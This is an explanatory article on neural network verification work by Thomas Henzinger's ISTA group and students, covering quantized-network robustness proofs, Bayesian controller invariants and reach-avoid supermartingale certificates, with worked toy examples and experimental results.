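# Thomas Henzinger's influence on neural network verification through his students and collaborators

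## Who worked with Henzinger on neural networks, and what did they try to prove?

Thomas A. Henzinger is a computer scientist at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), near Vienna. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing checks only the cases someone thought to try. For most of his career he studied programs, circuits and digitally controlled machines. From about 2019 his group turned to neural networks. A network's behaviour is learned from data and encoded in up to millions of numerical parameters, so engineers have no readable code to audit.

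Henzinger received his PhD from Stanford in 1991 and then worked at Cornell, Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken and EPFL in Lausanne, according to ISTA's page on the Thomas Henzinger group. He was the first president of ISTA, which opened in 2009 with 37 employees (ISTA factsheet), and held the post until 2022. Much of his reputation comes from his work in the 1990s, which he recalls in *Reminiscences of a Real-Time Researcher* (Henzinger, 2024). In that decade he and others developed the theory of hybrid automata, models that combine discrete switching with continuous change. The usual example is a thermostat with two modes, heating and idle. Within each mode the temperature follows a differential equation, and at certain temperatures the thermostat switches modes. Proving that the room never falls below 17 degrees involves infinitely many temperatures,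 so verification tools compute with whole sets of states at a time.

If a neural network replaces the thermostat's switching rule, the mathematical object is nearly the same, except that the rule is learned rather than written by a person. That alone would make learned controllers a natural subject for the group. Henzinger gave another reason in a talk for the 50th anniversary of ICALP, a European conference on theoretical computer science. Neural networks are a convenient way to represent continuous nonlinear functions, and they can be trained to supply both the controller and the main ingredient of its correctness proof, which leaves less work for the verifier. He had robots and autopilots in mind. But he gave the talk years after the group's first papers on neural networks, and the arrival of one student was probably as important in starting that work.

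### The people and their ties to Henzinger

Mathias Lechner came to ISTA in September 2018 with two degrees in computer engineering from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien). Henzinger supervised his PhD, which he finished in May 2022 with the thesis *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022). Radu Grosu, a professor at TU Wien, sat on the committee. In the acknowledgements, Lechner thanks Grosu for persuading him to do a PhD and for introducing him to both Henzinger and Daniela Rus, the MIT roboticist. He credits Henzinger's insistence on precision with teaching him how to phrase a research question. Lechner later co-founded Liquid AI.

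Đorđe Žikelić joined ISTA in the same month, after studying mathematics at Cambridge. Krishnendu Chatterjee supervised his PhD, with Petr Novotný of Masaryk University as co-supervisor, and Henzinger was a member of the committee. Žikelić had already written a paper with Chatterjee and Novotný during an internship at ISTA before his PhD began. In his thesis, *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (Žikelić, 2023), he writes that Henzinger "had a significant role in my PhD studies", and he mentions an early rotation project in Henzinger's group. Two chapters of the thesis are based on three papers that he wrote with Lechner, Chatterjee and Henzinger. He says his collaboration with Lechner did more for his development as a researcher than any other. In *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026), an article on AI systems that produce checkable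 evidence along with their results, Henzinger thanks Žikelić for "many stimulating discussions" of the subject.

Chatterjee wrote his PhD thesis on stochastic games under Henzinger at Berkeley and defended it in 2007, according to his CV at ISTA. Žikelić is therefore a student of Henzinger's student. Chatterjee moved to ISTA in 2009, the year it opened.

Chatterjee and Henzinger have written together since Berkeley, at first mostly about games on graphs, in which the nodes are the states of a system and the players move a token from node to node. In 2007 they and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic, a formal language for statements about what players can achieve. The three recount its history in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2026), written to mark a Test-of-Time award. In 2019 Chatterjee and Henzinger were among six authors who applied games to learned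 controllers. By 2025 they had also worked on quantum computing, and ISTA's list of the Henzinger group's publications includes their paper with Stefanie Muroya Lei on hardware-optimal quantum algorithms.

Henzinger is a co-author of 15 of the 28 papers on ISTA's list of Lechner's publications, not counting three preprints and the thesis. Žikelić is an author of eight of those 15, and Chatterjee of seven. Most of the other 13 come from Lechner's work with Grosu, Rus or both, in which Henzinger had no formal part. These counts don't show who had the ideas. Author order does not always help either, since the group's first two papers on quantized networks (networks that compute with low-precision integers) list their authors alphabetically. In 2023 ISTA gave its award for outstanding scientific achievement jointly to Lechner and Žikelić for their work on proving safety in machine-learning systems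 subject to chance.

Other former members of the group kept working on learned systems. Mirco Giacobbe wrote the first of those papers on quantized networks with Henzinger and Lechner in 2020. Two years later he was at the University of Birmingham and wrote *Neural Abstractions* with Abate and Edwards, which uses neural networks in place of the equations of a system under verification. Anna Lukina, who had a group at TU Delft by 2023, published a method for monitoring neural networks that year with Henzinger and Christian Schilling. Schilling had worked with Henzinger on hybrid automata shortly before.

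### Proving something about a single decision

The requirements that these people tried to prove are easiest to see on a network small enough to work through by hand. Take one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, invented for the purpose. The input x₁ is a car's speed and x₂ is the nearness of an obstacle, on arbitrary scales. The hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

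and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The car brakes if y is greater than 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2 the hidden values are 5 and 1, so y = 4 and the car brakes.

A requirement joins a condition on the inputs to a condition on the output. For example, it might say that y is greater than 1 whenever x₁ is between 2 and 4 and x₂ is between 1 and 3, which means the car still brakes if each sensor reading is off by at most 1. This is an instance of adversarial robustness, the property that no change to a given input within a stated size changes the network's decision. Real networks often lack it. Lechner's thesis gives an example from a mobile robot that takes commands by gesture. Its network classified a photograph as "stop" with 98.7% confidence, but after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice, it classified the picture as "speed up" with 99.9% confidence. Lechner points out that robustness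 always refers to particular inputs, so a network can be robust around one photograph but not around another.

One way to settle the question for the toy network is to hand it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The trick is to ask for a violation. The constraints state that x₁ lies between 2 and 4, that x₂ lies between 1 and 3, that the hidden units and the output obey their formulas, and that y is at most 1. Because of the "max" in h₂ there are two cases:

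- If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y comes to 2x₂. For y to be at most 1, x₂ would have to be at most 0.5, but it is at least 1.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 3.

Neither case has a solution, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. A solution would have been a specific input on which the car fails to brake.

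The drawback is that the number of cases can double with every hidden unit that might fall on either side of zero, so 30 such units allow more than a billion combinations. Solvers avoid most of these by pruning. But as Lechner recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, which means that no known method stays fast on all of them as they grow.

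Interval bounds take much less computation. These are lower and upper limits on each value in a network, computed layer by layer for a whole set of inputs. In the example, h₁ lies between 3 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so y lies between 3 − 3 = 0 and 7 − 0 = 7. Because the lower limit is not above 1, the method cannot prove the requirement, although it is true. The limits are loose because the calculation does not account for the hidden units sharing their inputs. The smallest h₁ needs x₁ = 2 and the largest h₂ needs x₁ = 4, so the two cannot occur together.

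What each method can establish depends on how large an error in the sensors the requirement allows:

| Largest error in each reading | Lower limit on y from interval bounds | True minimum of y | Interval bounds | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | proved | proved |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | undecided | proved |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | undecided | false, for example at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 |

A check based on interval bounds never approves a network that violates its requirement, but it fails to approve some that satisfy it. One remedy is to cut the region into pieces. In the middle row, splitting the range of x₁ into three equal parts and bounding each separately raises the lower limit on y to 4/3, which is enough to complete the proof. This is easy with two inputs, but the number of pieces grows rapidly as inputs are added, and much of the research in this field concerns ways to get tighter bounds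 without so many pieces. The toy example also assumes exact real arithmetic, which a network running on a cheap chip does not use. Lechner's thesis addressed this difference.

### Why a controller needs a certificate

So far, the network has made only a single decision. A controller works in a closed loop, where its output affects the system it controls and so helps determine its later inputs. Checks on single inputs can then make a network look either less safe or safer than it is. Lechner gives the example of a network that looks for other cars ten times a second. It can safely miss a car now and then if it finds it in the next frame. But if it always misses green cars, the vehicle will eventually crash, even if green cars are rare enough for the average accuracy to look fine.

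Conversely, a controller can pass a sensible check at every step and still fail. Suppose a car is p metres to the right of the centre of its lane, whose edges are 1.5 metres from the centre, and at each step the controller moves the car by −3p metres. The controller passes the check that it steers left when the car is too far right, and right when the car is too far left. But the new position is p − 3p = −2p, so a car that starts 0.1 metres right of centre moves to −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and then 1.6, which is outside the lane.

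Some methods try to catch this by looking several steps ahead and computing an envelope around everything the system might do over a fixed period, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. Covering all future time requires an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For example, if the controller instead moves the car by −0.5p, each step halves the car's distance from the centre. From any position within 1 metre of the centre, the next position is then within half a metre, so the positions within 1 metre form an invariant. Because all of them lie inside the lane, checking that single step proves that a car starting in the set stays in the lane for ever.

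An invariant is the simplest example of a certificate, which is a function on a system's states that proves a property of the system once some easily stated conditions have been checked. (The set can be expressed as the function 1 − |p|, which is zero or more exactly inside it.) In a set of lecture slides, Zikelic (2025) calls a certificate "a locally checkable witness of correctness". "Locally" means that the conditions concern only a state and its immediate successor, not a whole run of the system. Other properties need other functions. For example, |p| itself can show that the car approaches the centre, and does not merely stay in the lane, because it halves at every step. Control theorists call this a Lyapunov function, and they used such functions long before anyone trained a neural network.

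The invariant in the lane example was easy to guess, but invariants usually are not. A real car 10 centimetres from the edge and sliding outwards is still in its lane, but no steering will keep it there, so a valid invariant has to exclude that state and every other state from which the car cannot avoid leaving the lane. With a dozen interacting variables, nobody can work out that boundary by hand. *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) starts from the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. Researchers can therefore train a second neural network to be the certificate and then prove that it satisfies the conditions. If the training went badly, the proof fails, so it does no harm to guess the certificate by an unreliable method.

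Like the proof in the braking example, the final proof covers all inputs in a region and has the same problem with size. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically*, name scalability as the typical obstacle for the traditional approach. Even with a faster solver, the proof would concern only the equations that describe the car, so it would no longer apply if the real tyres gripped less well than the equations assume.

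The lane example also left out chance. If wind can push the car any distance, even though large pushes are improbable, then no set of positions inside the lane is an invariant, and we can at most hope to prove that the car stays in its lane with high probability. In a 2023 keynote on his work with Chatterjee, Lechner and Žikelić, Henzinger explained that the certificates for such systems are supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value.

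## What did Mathias Lechner's thesis establish about verifying neural networks?

The proof that the toy network always brakes assumed exact arithmetic. In a phone or a car, a network often runs on 8-bit integers instead, because multiplying two of them takes about a twentieth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers usually train the network at high precision and then round its numbers, which is called quantization. Rounding barely changes accuracy on test data, but Lechner showed that a property proved for the original network may not hold for the rounded one. Two chapters of his thesis develop ways to verify the rounded network itself. A third, on training robots to resist adversarial inputs, belongs to his work with Rus and Grosu. The last technical chapter returns to controllers in a closed loop, but with random weights.

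### How rounding can undo a proof

Lechner illustrates this with a network of seven neurons. One output equals the input. The other is a constant, computed by a chain of hidden units that starts from 1/2 for every input. The chain multiplies by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, multiplies by 3/2 again and then multiplies by 8, which in exact arithmetic gives 3/4, 1/4, 3/8 and 3. The network classifies an input as A if it is smaller than the constant output and as B if it is larger.

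Now suppose the hardware keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point and drops the rest. With three digits it can represent every value in the chain, so the output is still 3. With two digits, 3/8 becomes 1/4 and the output falls to 2. With one digit, the first 3/4 becomes 1/2, so the subtraction gives 1/2 instead of 1/4 and the output rises to 4.

| Binary digits after the point | Constant output | Input 1.5, changed by at most 1 | Input 4.5, changed by at most 2 |
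|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (same as exact) | 3 | robust | vulnerable |
| 2 | 2 | vulnerable, for example at 2.5 | robust |
| 1 | 4 | robust | vulnerable |

At input 1.5, the network loses its robustness when its precision drops from three digits to two, and regains it at one. A proof of robustness for the exact network therefore doesn't carry over to a rounded version, nor does a proof at one precision carry over to another. Jia and Rinard exploited even the tiny rounding errors of 32-bit floating point to construct attacks on a network that had passed verification in exact arithmetic.

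A seven-neuron network can be designed to show a particular effect, so Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner looked for the effect in a trained network. They used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Their network had 890 neurons, made up of 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 10 outputs. It classified 94.7% of the test images correctly. They rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits and checked, for each of 300 images, whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level, or two for the last hundred images, could alter the answer. They obtained a verdict at every precision for 244 images. All eight possible combinations of robust and vulnerable occurred across the original network, the 7-bit version and the 8-bit version.

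At 8 bits, seven of the 244 images were robust for the real-valued network but not for the rounded one, and one image was robust only for the rounded one. At 10 bits there was one of each. At 6 bits, a quarter of the images lost their robustness, but most of these cases were ordinary errors, since the 6-bit network misread 26.6% of the images even without tampering. These rates are rough, as Lechner acknowledges, because they come from a single network and a few hundred images. A faster, gradient-based search for attacks could not replace a proof, since it missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images on the 7-bit network.

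The group also checked a network for gender bias. They trained it on synthetic records of 1,000 students to predict mathematics scores from gender, parents' education and a few other features. In the data, the average score was 63.6 for female students and 68.7 for male students. They then used the solver to search for two students who differed only in gender but whose predicted scores differed by more than a given amount, and raised that amount until no such pair existed. The largest possible gap was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so ordinary testing did not reveal that rounding had made the bias worse.

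### Encoding the integer arithmetic

To get these verdicts, the solver had to reason about the same integers that a chip would compute. In a quantized network with F binary digits after the point, each integer stands for a multiple of 2^−F, and a unit computes

xᵢ = clamp(bᵢ + shift(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, F)).

The unit multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the products. It then shifts the sum F places to the right, dropping the surplus digits. Finally, it adds the bias bᵢ and clamps the result, replacing anything below zero with zero and anything above a fixed maximum with that maximum. Each of these steps is a standard operation on bit-vectors, which are strings of bits of a fixed length, and some SMT solvers handle them directly. As in the braking example, the solver searches for an input in the region that violates the requirement.

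Tools for verifying real-valued networks could not be applied directly to quantized networks, because they rely on the function max(0, x) consisting of two straight pieces. Rounding turns that function into a staircase with a step for every representable value.

The order of addition in the encoding made a large difference to solving time. A unit in the first hidden layer may add up 784 products. Hardware adds them one after another, but the researchers encoded the sum by splitting it into halves, splitting those again, and so on. The total is the same, yet the median time per image at 6 bits fell from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With the one-by-one version, the Boolector solver ran out of time on every image above 6 bits. With the balanced version, it took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and about 9 hours at 10. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits. The largest network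 the group verified this way had 2,238 neurons, and only its 6-bit version was feasible to verify.

### Is the quantized problem harder?

Part of this slowness might come from immature software, and part from the problem itself. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, gave the first theoretical evidence that the problem itself contributes. Verifying real-valued networks like the toy example is NP-complete, but a counterexample is quick to check once a solver has found it. They proved that the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. Most computer scientists believe that this class contains much harder problems than NP does, though nobody has proved it.

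Their proof starts from formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", a standard source of PSPACE-hard problems. If a formula has two quantities that can each be 0 or 1, there are four cases. We can list the first quantity's values in those cases as 0101 and the second's as 0011. A single bitwise AND of the two strings then gives 0001, the correct answer in all four cases. For 30 quantities the strings would need 1,073,741,824 bits, but writing that width down takes only ten digits. The network builds the long patterns with shifts and additions. For each "there exists", it has an input that lists the chosen value in every case, and the requirement on the outputs evaluates the formula bit by bit.

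The problem is harder because a short description can represent an enormous computation. A counterexample may itself be a billion bits long, with no obvious way to check it quickly.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) worked out how much of the result depends on billion-bit integers, which no chip uses. If the network has a fixed precision, such as 8 bits, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when the bit width is a number supplied with the problem and the requirement can also refer to individual bits. With ordinary linear requirements, it stays NP-complete even if the width varies. In their introduction, Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to the richer language for requirements alone, but by their own theorem that language does not raise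 the complexity when the precision is fixed.

This makes the theorem a weaker explanation for why the tools were slow. Henzinger and colleagues had suggested that it accounted for some of the gap between tools for quantized and real-valued networks, but the quantized networks had only 6 to 10 bits. They did note that most practical requirements don't need the full language they had assumed. Two problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in practice, and the staircase probably better explains the slowness on networks people actually use.

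### Three ways to shrink the constraints

The same paper did far more for the running times. It simplifies the constraints before the solver starts, in three ways:

- Interval bounds show which parts of the clamp matter. If a unit's sum can never be positive, its output is zero and the solver has nothing left to decide there.
- Each sum gets only as many bits as it needs. The earlier encoding would reserve 23 bits for a sum of 784 products in a 6-bit network. If the interval bounds show that the sum stays between −100 and 100, then 8 bits are enough.
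- Repeated products are computed once. Low precision leaves few distinct weights, so the same multiplication recurs, and 6x is just 3x shifted one place to the left.

The test network had the same layer sizes as before and ran at 6 bits. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are two SAT solvers that Boolector can use internally. Each table entry is the number of MNIST images for which the solver reached a verdict within the time limit.

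| Largest change to each pixel | Images checked | Earlier encoding, Lingeling | Earlier encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time per solved image fell from 8,803 seconds with Lingeling to 5 seconds, a factor of about 1,800, which is the basis for the claimed speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. Part of this gain came from the newer engine, CaDiCaL, which alone cut the old encoding's median to 2,798 seconds. The mean improved less, from 3,931 seconds with CaDiCaL and the old encoding to 90. These times exclude every image on which the solver ran out of time, and the new encoding solved many that the old one did not, so the ratios probably understate the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the new encoding solved 194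 of 264 images and the old one at most 52.

Nearly all of the gain came from pruning with interval bounds. When Henzinger and colleagues switched it off, the number of solved MNIST images dropped from 318 to 88, whereas switching off either of the other techniques reduced it by only two or three. The old encoding solved 115 images with the same engine, so the other two techniques seem to have made results worse when used without pruning. The researchers suspect that these techniques tie variables together in ways that hinder Boolector's quick first search.

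### Controllers with random weights

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution rather than a single number. A controller that uses such a network draws new weights every time it acts, and the spread of the outputs over many draws indicates how uncertain the prediction is. This uncertainty estimate is useful in robotics and medicine, where data are noisy, but the random sampling makes safety hard to guarantee.

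The lane example shows why. Its controller moved the car by −0.5p, which halved its distance p from the centre at each step. If −0.5 is replaced by a random weight w from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, w has no largest possible value. A car 1 metre off centre leaves its lane if w exceeds 0.5. Such a draw lies more than ten standard deviations above the mean and will practically never happen, but its probability is not zero. The controller is therefore unsafe by a strict definition, under which no possible run may reach an unsafe state. The same is true of almost any network with Gaussian weights.

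In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) argue that estimating a high probability of safety by simulation is not enough, because even 99.9% is too low with millions of vehicles on the road, and a simulation covers only a finite time. They instead restrict which weights the controller can draw. If the controller in the lane example rejects every w more than two standard deviations from the mean, then w lies between −0.7 and −0.3. Each step then multiplies the distance from the centre by between 0.3 and 0.7, so the positions within 1 metre of the centre are again an invariant, and the car stays in its lane forever.

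For a whole network, Lechner and colleagues allow each weight to vary within a distance ε of its mean. They need an invariant that works for every permitted combination of weights, including a different combination at each step. A second, ordinary network represents the invariant, which is the set of states for which that network's output is zero or more. The set has to include all starting states and no unsafe ones, and no permitted step may lead out of it. A constraint solver searches for violations of these conditions. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and retrain the second network, in a learner-verifier loop. After each successful proof, they try a larger ε, until an attempt fails or time runs out.

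The method succeeded on three small control tasks. The table gives the largest ε for which the method found a proof, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the weights, and the running time.

| Task | Random weights from the second layer on | All weights random |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ, 760 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2σ, 40 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ, 154 s | 1.5σ, 225 s |

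Retraining on the counterexamples was essential. Without it, the first guess at an invariant was valid in only one of the six cases, and only for 0.2σ.

A limit of 2σ keeps about 95% of each weight's draws, so it changes the network little. A limit of 0.5σ rejects more than 60% of them and shrinks each weight's standard deviation to less than a third of its original value, which removes much of the uncertainty that was the reason for using a Bayesian network. The controller for the linear system has 65 weights and biases, and at 0.5σ they would all fall within the limit together about once in 10²⁷ attempts. Lechner therefore redraws only the ones that fall outside, which is valid because the draws are independent.

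The experiments used very small problems, with 16 hidden units in each controller and two or three variables describing the system. The verifier also requires the exact equations of motion, which were piecewise linear in the experiments. A failed search for an invariant does not show that the controller is unsafe. The method treats only the weights as random, and Lechner and Žikelić used supermartingales to handle wind or other outside disturbances.

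### After the thesis

In his thesis's conclusion, Lechner proposed training quantized networks from the start so that interval bounds could prove them robust. Six months later he had done this with Žikelić, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Rus. Their method, described in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), computes interval bounds during training and applies the chip's rounding to both limits. The limits remain valid because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. A decision is provably robust if the lower limit for the chosen class is above the upper limits for all the others, and training pushes the network towards meeting this condition.

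A staircase is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Lechner and colleagues therefore keep the rounding when they compute the outputs and leave it out when they compute the gradient. The group found that low precision makes this kind of training difficult. They also built a checker that always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which is possible because a region contains only finitely many integer inputs. Unlike the SMT solvers, the checker runs entirely on graphics processors (GPUs).

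Other researchers dropped bit-vectors. Zhang and colleagues' QVIP (2022), which *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites, uses integer linear programming, in which all constraints are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Rounding fits this format because n is x/2^F rounded down exactly when n is a whole number and n ≤ x/2^F < n + 1. Lechner had suggested a similar route in his thesis. Another tool, QEBVerif, addresses the different question of how large an error quantization can introduce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) continues that line of work and cites both tools and the paper by Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić. In 2025, Henzinger's own group turned to networks built from logic gates, which need no rounding because they compute only with single bits.

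Lechner was pessimistic about the field when he finished his thesis in 2022. He wrote that few people used verification methods in practice, because the methods did not scale and networks that were both accurate and robust were hard to train. Unless that changed, he expected verification of learned components to remain "a pure research area without much practical significance". He did not think faster computers would solve the problem, since the networks people deploy are growing too. He also complained that researchers were split among half a dozen communities with different terminology, and that people in machine learning were rewarded more for new methods than for careful study of existing ones. He recommended shared benchmarks and competitions, which had helped improve solvers for Boolean formulas. He predicted that the verification methods with the most impact would run on GPUs and similar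 chips, unlike the solvers in his thesis.

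## How can a learned controller be proved safe when chance affects what happens?

Supermartingales, the certificates for systems subject to chance, came from research on randomized programs. For example, a loop might run while a counter is above zero, and each pass might lower the counter by 1 with probability 2/3 or raise it by 1 with probability 1/3. No number of passes is certain to end the loop, but the counter falls by an average of 1/3 per pass, which is enough to prove that the loop ends with probability 1. The counter is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative quantity that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the program stops. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013.

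Chatterjee and Žikelić both worked in this field. Žikelić's 2017 internship paper introduced stochastic invariants, sets of states that a program leaves with only a limited probability. Three of the five technical chapters of Žikelić's thesis are about programs, including one on analysing a program in reverse to prove that it never stops. The other two extend the use of supermartingales to neural controllers.

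The extension to systems affected by chance began with *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021). They proved that if a controlled system has a ranking supermartingale, it reaches a target region with probability 1. They also used results about the running time of programs, some of them Chatterjee's, to put an upper bound on how long this takes. They found the supermartingale with a learner-verifier loop, which Chang, Roohi and Gao had used in 2019 for systems without chance. The main papers name Lechner and Žikelić as equal contributors.

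### Four conditions on one function

The car must reach its target without hitting anything on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) therefore introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a continuous function V on the system's states, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. If V meets four conditions, then with probability at least p, for a chosen p below 1, the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set (the reach-avoid property).

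For example, a system with its controller built in might have a single variable x, whose next value is 0.5x + 0.1 or 0.5x − 0.1 with equal chance. Runs start anywhere between −1 and 1. The target is every state less than 0.2 from zero, and the unsafe set is every state at least √10 (about 3.16) from zero. The aim is to use V = x² to prove success with probability 0.9.

| Condition | What V must satisfy | In the example |
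|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | V is never below 0 | a square is never negative |
| Start | V is at most 1 in every starting state | x² is at most 1 |
| Safety | V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state | x² is at least 10 |
| Expected decrease | V falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 on average, from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p) | x² falls by at least 0.02 |

Only the last row needs calculation. The squares of the two possible next states average 0.25x² + 0.01, so V falls by 0.75x² − 0.01 on average. Outside the target, this decrease is smallest at a distance of 0.2 from zero, where it is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

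We can see why these conditions suffice by tracking V over many runs. We record V on each run until it reaches 10 or the run reaches the target. If V reaches 10 first, we record 10 from then on, and if the run reaches the target first, we record 0. The average of the recorded values starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so at most a tenth of the runs can reach 10. Since V must reach 10 before a run can enter the unsafe set, at most a tenth of the runs enter it. The remaining runs cannot continue forever without reaching the target, because V is expected to fall by at least 0.02 at each step until they do, and it cannot go below zero. At least nine in ten runs therefore reach the target safely. For other values of p, 1/(1 − p) replaces 10.

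The bound is correct but loose. From a start within 1 of zero, the next state is at most 0.6 from zero, so this system never comes near the unsafe set. It can miss the target only if the pushes go in the same direction forever, which has probability zero. The certificate V = x⁴ gives a tighter bound. Its value is still at most 1 at the start, but it is at least 100 in the unsafe set, and it still falls by at least 0.0008 on average outside the target, which proves a bound of 99%. The bound on the expected time is also loose. Lechner and colleagues showed that the expected number of steps to the target is at most the starting value of V divided by ε. For V = x² and a start at 1, this gives 50 steps, but the true average is 3.5.

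The reach-avoid supermartingale combines two older certificates. It reduces to a ranking supermartingale when there is no unsafe set and p is 1, and it essentially becomes a stochastic barrier function when there is no target. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas used stochastic barrier functions in 2007 to prove safety alone.

### Training the controller and checking the certificate

Nobody can be expected to guess V for a real system, so Žikelić and colleagues represent both V and the controller as neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. They first train the controller by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding it in the target set and penalizing it in the unsafe set. The learner then adjusts both networks together to reduce a loss that grows wherever V violates one of its conditions. V doesn't have to be trained to be non-negative, because its last layer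 can output only positive numbers.

The verifier divides the state space into a grid. On each cell that overlaps the starting set, it uses interval bounds to confirm that V is at most 1, and it treats the unsafe set in the same way. The expected decrease is harder to check because it involves an average over the random disturbance. Methods for systems without chance could pass the whole condition to a solver. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains that doing so here would require a formula for the expected value of a neural network, and that it is unclear how to obtain one or whether one exists in general. Sampling only estimates the expected value, so it cannot prove that the condition holds.

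They solve this by cutting the range of the disturbance into cells and using interval bounds to find an upper limit on V for each cell. They then average these limits, weighted by each cell's probability. Suppose the push in the example is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 1, the expected value of V after one step is about 0.253. A single cell gives an upper limit of 0.36, two cells give 0.305 and ten give 0.263. The limit is never below the true value, and more cells bring it as close to that value as the proof requires.

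This settles the condition at one state, but there are infinitely many states between the grid points. To cover them, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of V, the controller and the system's equations, and suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most τL_V. It changes the controller's action by at most τL_π, the next state by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), and the value of V there by at most L_V times as much. Altogether the expected decrease can shrink by at most τK, where

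K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If V falls by more than τK on average at every relevant grid point, it also falls everywhere in between.

In the example, the slope of x² is at most 6.3 in the region that matters, and moving the state changes the next state by half as much, so K is about 9.5. To keep Kτ below the decrease of 0.02, τ has to be below about 0.0021, which takes about 1,400 grid points for a single variable. A grid with finer cells only where they are needed would be much smaller, because V is steepest far from zero, while its decrease is smallest next to the target. Žikelić and colleagues do this to a limited extent by splitting cells that fail the check. They also penalize large Lipschitz constants during training, since smoother networks allow a coarser grid.

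When a check fails, the states that caused the failure are returned to the learner, as in the work on Bayesian networks. A new round can produce a worse candidate than the last, so more rounds do not guarantee a proof.

### What the experiments proved

The 2021 experiments used a linear system and an inverted pendulum, each with two variables and random disturbances. The controllers were already trained, so the loop only had to find a ranking supermartingale. This took four rounds and 559 seconds for the linear system, and two rounds and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

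In the 2022 paper, the loop also trained the controllers. The paper included a third task, also with two variables, in which an agent had to pass between two obstacles. For comparison, the researchers took the earlier method, which ignores the unsafe set during training, and afterwards calculated the probability of success that its certificate implied. The table gives the highest probability that each method proved.

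| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% |

The time limit was three hours, and the paper does not give individual running times. The comparison makes a good case for training for both requirements, but the guarantees are weak. A 92.1% guarantee allows the pendulum to fail about once in 13 runs, and the same researchers had already called 99.9% too low for cars. As in the worked example, the true probabilities may be much higher than the proven ones. The linear task was also fairly easy, since every run started within 0.05 of the target.

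Another experiment tested whether the loop could repair a poor controller, trained with 20 initial iterations of reinforcement learning instead of 100. With the controller held fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could change the controller too, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum, so a reasonable starting controller seems necessary.

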